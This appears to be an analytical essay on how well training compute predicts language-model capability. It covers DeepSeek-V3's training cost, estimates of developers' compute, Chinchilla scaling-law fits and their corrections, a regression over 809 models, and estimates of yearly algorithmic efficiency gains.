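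On either reading, these percentages don't show how much compute went to final runs, which an outsider would need to know to infer training compute from a budget. One week would also be a poor sample, since a single large run can use most of one week's compute and be finished by the next. Regular figures would be more useful, and outsiders might be able to check them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

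### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

The best-known training cost in AI is about $5.6 million, for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). It used H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million.

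The number of hours is believable. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that makes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip must then have averaged 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 33% of its 16-bit peak, which is near the top of Denain and Wu's range but not beyond it. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Measured against the 8-bit peak, its utilisation was only about half as high, so utilisation figures mean little unless they come with the number format.)

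DeepSeek said in the same report that the $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. If the final run made up between 10% and 23% of its R&D compute spending, as at the three companies above, DeepSeek spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute to produce this model. This is a guess, because DeepSeek has not published its accounts.

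In January 2025 many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American developers were spending, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 was about 900 times as large, but it covered a year of research, while DeepSeek's figure covered a single training run. Comparing two final runs is fairer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat on most benchmarks, took 30.84 million H100-hours by Josephson's count, or $62 million at the same $2 an hour. DeepSeek's run cost about one-eleventh as much and used about one-eleventh as many operations, so DeepSeek saved money through better training methods rather than cheaper chips.

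### How fast spending and compute are growing

Leading developers are rapidly increasing their spending on compute. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so they are weak evidence of how fast training spending is growing.

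The supply of chips is growing more slowly than OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Unless the two companies are paying more and more per operation, they must be taking a rising share of the world's new chips, which they can't do for many more years.

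AI chips have historically delivered about 30% to 40% more computation per dollar each year, but rental prices have not followed this trend lately. H100s rented for about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, but the price had risen to $2.74 by October 2026, presumably because demand exceeded supply.

OpenAI's cloud spending rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity more than quadrupled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The capacity estimates are rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that OpenAI paid noticeably less per operation in 2025, apparently because newer chips offered better value.

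The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to about 2024. It is hard to tell whether that rate has continued, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and developers no longer publish their compute figures.

### Estimating compute from outside

If analysts know a model's parameters and training tokens, they can multiply them, as with DeepSeek-V3. The leading American developers now keep both numbers secret, so analysts have to work from the hardware. Epoch AI used evidence including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona to estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges give 86 million chip-hours, and the high ends give 396 million. At 30% utilisation, that is 9 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

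Less evidence is available for other models, so the estimated ranges are wider. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo is 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. For the early reasoning models, it assumed that the additional training used 1% to 30% as much compute as training the underlying model.

Analysts can estimate a developer's total computing capacity more accurately than the compute used in a single training run. OpenAI disclosed that its chips drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's purchases each year matched Nvidia's sales mix. It then divided the power by what each type of chip draws once installed, about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 for a GB200. This gave the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending and rental prices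 gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gave 384,000 and the spending method 506,000.

But total capacity is a poor guide to the size of a training run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. A tenth of that capacity, running for three months in 8-bit format at 30% utilisation, would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a fifth of that compute to train. Anthropic evidently could have trained much larger models but used its chips for other things.

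Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates of training compute can be off by up to a factor of 30. If an estimate of 10^26 FLOP were too high by that much, the true figure would be about 3 × 10^24, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. About half of the models in Ritchie's data have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. Ritchie wants developers to publish their compute figures, which they already have to work out for regulators.

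### What a difference in budgets reveals

Total budgets are a rough guide to total compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, and it ended the year with an estimated 68% of OpenAI's capacity. A forecast based on spending alone would have underestimated Anthropic's relative capacity by a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI suggests several reasons, including that Anthropic relies more on cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, and that it may have added much of its capacity late in the year. Part of the gap may also be an error, because the figure for Anthropic's power comes from a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors.

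Budgets are a much worse guide to the compute in a final run. Two developers can differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the share of compute that goes to R&D, judging by the change at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025. They can also differ by about 2.4 in the share of R&D spending that goes to final runs, 2 in the price they pay, and 2.3 in utilisation. If these differences are independent, they typically combine to a factor of about 4. At worst, if one developer has the advantage in all four, they multiply to about 17.

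A fourfold difference in budget makes it likely, but not certain, that the richer developer's largest run used more compute. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute, which is enough to conclude that its largest run used more, though the two developers' final runs differed only about 15-fold in cost. The leading developers are much closer together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them, and the largest, OpenAI, had less than three times the capacity of the smallest, SpaceXAI, at the end of 2025. With differences that small, budgets are a better guide to how many experiments each developer can afford than to which of them has trained the largest model.

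## From training compute to capability when methods are held fixed

A developer that increases training compute without changing its methods can predict quite accurately how far the loss will fall. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This is the best evidence that compute predicts capability. Predictions of test scores are less reliable, though, and compute is an even weaker predictor when developers use different methods.

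### The scaling law

Developers make such predictions with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to many smaller training runs. The best-known one dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, according to the results, and the formula took its name:

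L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, since even that model could not predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss. The constants A and B scale the two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

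Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. The losses use natural logarithms (−ln p instead of −log2 p), so one unit equals 1.44 bits.

Training compute, C, comes in through the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens, so the first term falls and the second rises. To find the best split, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) replaces D with C/(6N) and sets the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

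αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the 2022 exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.155. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.155, or 0.70, so it removes 30%.

| Training compute | Best model size | Best amount of data | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
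| 10^24 FLOP | 52 billion parameters | 3.2 trillion tokens | 0.207 | 1.900 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 148 billion parameters | 11.2 trillion tokens | 0.145 | 1.838 |

A tenfold increase in training compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The total loss falls by only 3%, because most of it is irreducible. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of the reducible loss that remains, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute.

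### What later replications changed

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The 2022 values fitted these runs badly for two reasons. The 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The early stop explained an oddly narrow confidence interval, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

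The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss instead of 30%, so the main result still holds. The recommended split of compute changed more, from about 70 training tokens per parameter under the 2022 values to about 20 under the corrected ones. DeepMind had already used the lower ratio for Chinchilla, based on two other methods.

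Predictions for much larger runs also changed. Training the largest model in the 2022 experiments on the largest data set would have taken 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 2,000 times as much compute.

| Training compute | Predicted loss, 2022 values | Predicted loss, 2024 values |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.295 | 2.306 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.900 | 1.960 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.795 | 1.880 |

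The two versions almost agree within the range of the experiments, but at 10^26 FLOP they differ by 0.085, nearly three times the improvement that the 2022 values predict from another tenfold increase in compute. A developer can reduce this error by fitting its own law to larger runs, but an outsider who relies on a published formula can't.

Prediction error also depends on the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) reports that, on one collection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A newer formula, in which model size and data interact, roughly halved the error inside the range. Its advantage far outside the range varied from almost nothing to about sixfold, depending on which runs the researchers fitted.

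### Equal compute, unequal loss

The worked example assumes that the developer wants the lowest possible loss for its training compute, but many developers don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for that purpose. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers often train one on far more text than the formula gives. Suppose a developer with 10^24 FLOP makes its model a quarter of the best size and trains it on four times as many tokens. By the 2024 values, the best split would have reached the same loss with about half the compute. The smaller model could still be a sensible choice if it will serve millions of customers, but an outsider who knows only the FLOP count would overestimate it.

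Developers can also split their compute badly by mistake. Before 2022, many of them followed a 2020 scaling law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues that favoured training very large models on little data. GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the Chinchilla split cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters).

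The formula also assumes that developers have enough fresh text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a version for developers who run short, in which repeated tokens bring diminishing returns.

### From loss to test scores

A steady fall in loss can produce very uneven progress on a given task. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Scores on many benchmarks therefore follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. They stay near zero or the level of guessing, climb steeply, and level off near the top. Forecasting is hardest from the lower part of the curve, because a score that is about to climb looks much like one that will stay flat through another hundredfold increase in compute.

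A scaling law for loss can't predict whether a model will get a multiple-choice question right, because the loss depends only on the probability of the right option. To answer correctly, the model must also give that option a higher probability than any wrong one. Suppose a larger model raises the right option from 20% to 30%, so its loss on that answer falls. If it also raises a wrong option from 15% to 35%, it now gets the question wrong.

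Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, because chance deviations from the trend partly cancel. If single-task scores typically deviate from the trend by 7 points, and the deviations are independent, the average of 25 tasks will typically deviate by only 1.4 points. Deviations that all the tasks share, such as those from a poor choice of training data, don't cancel.

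*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting the benchmark scores of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Some methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as the common factor behind a model's scores on many benchmarks, and then used it to predict the score on a particular benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index could serve as that general measure.

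Forecasts of scores on individual benchmarks have had mixed success. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it also described a reasoning test on which larger models had done progressively worse until GPT-4 did very well. Later researchers used small models to forecast the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Their forecasts were within 2 points on four benchmarks and off by an average of 7 points on the other four. Scores on those last four also fluctuated between copies of the same model saved at nearby points in training, so part of the error was noise that no method could have predicted.

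Choosing between two methods is easier than forecasting a score. Researchers who compared pairs of training data sets using models of 150 million parameters picked the better one for a model of a billion parameters about 80% of the time. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried did better for the same compute. This accuracy is useful, but a developer that makes many such choices will get a fair number wrong. Patel proposes forecasting with proxy measures other than loss.

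So compute predicts loss very well and average scores fairly well when the method stays the same, but rival developers use different methods.

### A comparison of 809 models

The most detailed attempt to separate compute from method comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measure capability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects, after correcting the scores for guessing. They fit this regression:

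ln(y/(1−y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + date effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the share of questions a model gets right. The left-hand side is the log-odds of y, which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The date effect captures improvements that all developers share, the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage (the "secret sauce"), and the remainder captures what is specific to one model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 10% to 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

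Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all the models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and a residual 32% to 47% is specific to individual models.

Mertens and colleagues convert the developer effects into multiples of training compute. A factor of 5 means that a company's models score as well as small developers' models trained with five times as much compute.

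| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 |
| Microsoft | 61 |
| 01.AI | 23 |
| xAI | 13 |
| OpenAI | 10 |
| Anthropic | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 |
| Google | 6 |
| Meta | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 |

Nvidia and Microsoft, at the top of this table, look more efficient than they were because the figures exclude the compute used to train other models they relied on. Nvidia made its small Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text that other models had written.

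The gaps within companies are almost as large. After adjusting for date and compute, a major developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. On a test of competition mathematics, the gap is 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained models specifically for mathematics. Errors in the compute figures must account for part of these gaps, but probably not most.

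A gap of 41-fold gives a rough idea of how often compute ranks two models correctly. If efficiency varies along a bell curve when measured in powers of ten, and two models come from the same period and from equally good developers, then the model with more compute scores higher this often:

| Compute advantage | Chance of the higher score |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% |
| 3 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 87% |
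| 100 times | 99% |

These figures would be lower if the developers also differed in skill, and higher if flagship models varied less than small experimental ones, which seems likely. Still, the leading developers differed less than threefold in computing capacity at the end of 2025. With a gap that small, compute only modestly predicts which of them has the best model.

### How much of frontier progress came from compute

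Mertens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about the frontier, attributing 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. They suggest that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to it. The best model from the first year of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best from the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. They calculate that training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models and that the share of performance due to compute rose from 77% to 88%.

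This kind of share depends on the baseline, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The change between the two models is more informative. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta +0.3. The remaining −1.3 means GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected from its compute.

There is a simpler explanation for that −1.3, which is that the compute figure is too high. OpenAI has never published one, so the researchers relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. These put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips and days that OpenAI used implies only 9 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26, or 10 to 44 times less. The effect of compute is also uncertain. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the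 log-odds, against 1.10 among the smaller half. The share of the rise that compute explains therefore depends heavily on which figures one uses:

| Growth in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | At 0.79 per tenfold | At 0.47 per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000-fold (LifeArchitect.ai) | 115% | 68% |
| 110- to 500-fold (Epoch AI) | 64–84% | 38–50% |

The bottom right corner is probably too pessimistic. If the compute figures for the largest models are too high, they also flatten the fitted line and make the 0.47 too low. Compute most likely accounts for about half to four-fifths of the rise.

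Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and report that compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, which they put at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure seems to count all of the model's parameters, and counting only the active ones gives about 3.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3 therefore used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and at 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, that explains about a quarter of the rise from 30.2% to 73.2%. The same mistake would help explain why DeepSeek, which most people in the field consider very efficient, comes last in the table of developers.

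So with the correct FLOP count, the robustness check supports the opposite conclusion. However, DeepSeek was catching up with the leaders, so its case is weaker evidence of what it takes to advance the frontier.

The study also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because its data don't cover the compute such models use when answering. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest single factor.

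### What the developers disclosed later

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is hard to reconcile with the view that frontier capability depends mainly on compute. Those models therefore probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, and they were far more capable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that total training compute now reflects capability much less well than pretraining loss does. He added that a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

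Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, went further, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. Anthropic can't see its peers' training data, so the second claim is partly a guess, and it makes Anthropic look good. Anthropic also has an interest in the policy debate, although here it was arguing for a stricter threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which it expected to affect its own models more than most other developers'.

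The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The dataset of 809 models ends in March 2025, before most of the models that Anthropic was describing. The regression also compares models from the same period, whereas Anthropic's statement is mainly about progress from one year to the next, so both could be right. Anthropic also said "most", which allows for exceptions. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement.

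The published loss curves could settle part of this question if they included compute figures. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's pretraining loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has also fallen much faster since early 2026. Either company might have switched to better methods, started much larger pretraining runs, or both. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would love to see OpenAI's chart plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. That would help show how much of the fall came from compute.

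### Why a raw correlation gives compute too much credit

A scaling law holds for one recipe, meaning one combination of architecture, data and training procedure. When analysts plot the capability of many developers' models against compute, they are comparing different recipes. The developers with the most compute may also have the best recipes, because the budgets that pay for chips also pay for researchers, licensed data and thousands of small experiments.

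Suppose developer A uses ten times as much compute as B and has a recipe three times as efficient. A's effective compute is 30 times B's, so if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, A's log-odds are 1.17 higher. An analyst who knows only the FLOP counts will conclude that ten times the compute adds 1.17, when it adds only 0.79. If B raises the money for a tenfold larger run but keeps its old recipe, the analyst's forecast will be too high.

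This error matters less if the aim is only to rank developers. If richer developers reliably have better methods, compute predicts who is ahead more accurately than it would through its own effect alone, much as a large military budget may predict victory partly because rich countries fight better. The error matters more when predicting what would happen if a government subsidised chips for a weak developer or restricted a strong one's supply.

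Developer effects are supposed to remove this bias, but they can't do so for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where it matters most. Every model from these companies in the 809 falls in the larger half of the major developers' models. Without their smaller models for comparison, the regression can barely separate the effect of better training methods from that of more compute. OpenAI's estimated efficiency factor, for example, is 10, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 550.

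Comparing models from the same company avoids only some of this. A company may give its flagship the best data and its most experienced staff, which makes compute look more effective than it is. It may also train its small models to imitate the flagship, which makes compute look less effective. The best evidence would come from training runs of different sizes that use one frontier recipe and are tested on the same benchmarks, but the leading developers keep the results of such runs secret.

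## How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Each year, better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3 to about 60, depending on the estimate. Over two years, the low estimate compounds to a factor of 9 and the high estimate to 3,600. Much of the disagreement comes from poor data, and some from researchers using the same term for different quantities.

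### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed level

The simplest way to measure how fast algorithmic efficiency improves is to pick a capability level, find the first model that reached it, and see how much less compute later models needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

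Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, plus 10% for post-training, it took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B followed about seven and a half months later. It uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token and took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one-eleventh as much, yet it scored higher. Raising the ratio to the power of 12/7.5 converts it to a yearly factor:

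yearly factor = 11^(12/7.5) ≈ 46

The newer model used only about a third as much inference compute as the older model on the same tests, estimated at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so its better results can't be explained by more inference compute. It reasons before it answers and generated about seven times as many tokens, but each token took far less arithmetic. The two models were also about equally capable before post-training.

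Two models are too few to establish a trend in algorithmic efficiency. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, it would improve 5^12-fold, or about 244 million times, in a year. The gap exists because Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level of capability, not because methods improved fivefold in a month.

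Scher therefore used many models from 2023 to 2025. The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, Scher picked out the models that had reached the level with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. These are the results for seven of the levels:

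| Score to reach | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |

The median over all twelve levels is 16×. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, is 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. The median is more trustworthy because the average depends heavily on the implausibly high figure for a score of 45. Without that level, the average falls to about 25×.

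The method also tends to overstate progress. Only the models with the lowest compute estimates determine the line, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is likely to end up on it. Even if methods never improved, the lowest estimate would keep falling as more models came out, because a few of the estimates would be much too low. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, largely because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models.

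### Fitting a scaling law that improves with time

Instead of choosing a capability level, researchers can fit one equation to all the models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this for pretraining, with 231 models and data from 2012 to 2023. It starts from the Chinchilla formula and lets parameters and data become more productive over time:

L = E + A/(N × q_N)^α + B/(D × q_D)^β

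Here q_N and q_D are the productivity of parameters and of data, and each grows by a constant percentage per year. If q_D doubles, a model learns as much from half as many tokens. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8×, per year. Most people quote it as 3×. The 95% interval, recalculated with updated data, runs from 1.5× to 64×.

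*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that a fit like this in effect averages over many performance levels, so there is no need to pick one. But it needs a lot of good data, which are scarce, and it assumes a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right. The 3× estimate is best read as a historical rate, because it leaves out post-training and the data end before the first reasoning models.

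### The statistical model behind the ECI

To measure more recent progress, Ho and colleagues replaced loss with the capability scores behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, GPT-4.5, with a capability of 2.09, should score 57%, and GPT-5, with 2.65, should score 88%.

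A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving the WinoGrande test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale, where one unit equals about 24 ECI points.

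Neither compute nor dates enter this first step, so the capability scores don't presuppose any answer about efficiency. Compute comes in through a second equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Ho and colleagues had usable data for three such families (Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units of capability.

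Once k is known, b for any model is simply C − k × ln(F). Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. (They left out distilled models, meaning those trained to imitate a larger one.) Now take two models with the same capability, released a year apart:

k × ln(F₁) + b₁ = k × ln(F₂) + b₂

F₁/F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/k) = exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

So the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is consistent with how fast training runs grew. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year, so if better methods contributed 0.30, compute must have contributed the other 0.25. At k = 0.168, compute would have to grow 4.5-fold a year to contribute that much, and the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024.

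The weak point is k, because it sits in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. They also tried several other approaches to much the same data:

| Approach | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
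| The same, following the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Regression of capability on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Least compute at each capability level | 10× | 2–400× |

The 2.7× is probably too low, because a line through all the models counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute, which makes k too large. The regression on compute and date is meant to separate the two effects, but compute and date are too closely correlated for it to do so reliably.

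### Published estimates

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) modelled METR's time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3× a year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He guessed 10× a year with post-training included, but added that his guess might change from one day to the next.

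| Source | Evidence | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons since 2019 | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, mostly 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| MIRI | Least compute per score level, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× |
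| Epoch AI | Judgement from all of these | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists some figures that agree closely: the eight-month halving from the data up to 2023, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025, and an estimate of about 3× from the falling prices of AI models. The agreement carries less weight because the price estimate concerns the cost of using models rather than training them, and Amodei did not explain his figure.

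### Catching up with the frontier and advancing it

The high estimates mostly measure something different from the low ones. The catch-up rate describes how much less compute a developer needs in 2026 to match the best model of 2025. The frontier rate describes how much improvements in methods help a developer surpass that model. Measuring the frontier rate directly would require knowing how much compute the methods of 2025 would have needed to produce the best model of 2026. Nobody did that enormous training run, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

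Catching up usually takes less compute than getting there first. The follower knows that the goal is achievable, often knows roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's output. Alibaba used its larger models to help train Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP figure doesn't include the compute that went into those larger models. Such imitation reduces the compute needed to reach the teacher's level but does little to help a developer surpass it.

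The catch-up rate also depends on how efficiently the first model used compute. In Scher's data, the first model to score 45 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later using an estimated tenth or so of the compute. OpenAI's o1 had probably reached that level two months before Grok 3 and may well have used less compute, but it isn't in the data because nobody has a good estimate of its training compute. The trend line therefore starts too high and falls too steeply.

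One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, another model with a reputation for using a lot of compute for its ability, accounted for most of Scher's result. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The two models therefore raised the weighted average but did not account for most of it. The critic accepted this, and he and Scher ended up with similar predictions for the following year. Scher expected the compute needed to match a leading open model to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected 13-fold.

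### Errors in the scores and in the compute figures

Developers can train models for particular benchmarks, which makes recent models look more efficient than they are. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing capability on benchmarks for which major developers report results with capability on other benchmarks. Capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If real, the difference is equivalent to about a factor of 2 in compute at k = 0.168. If it had built up over two and a half years, it would have inflated the yearly efficiency factor by about a third. That could raise a true 4.5× to 6×, but it is too small to raise 3× to 20×.

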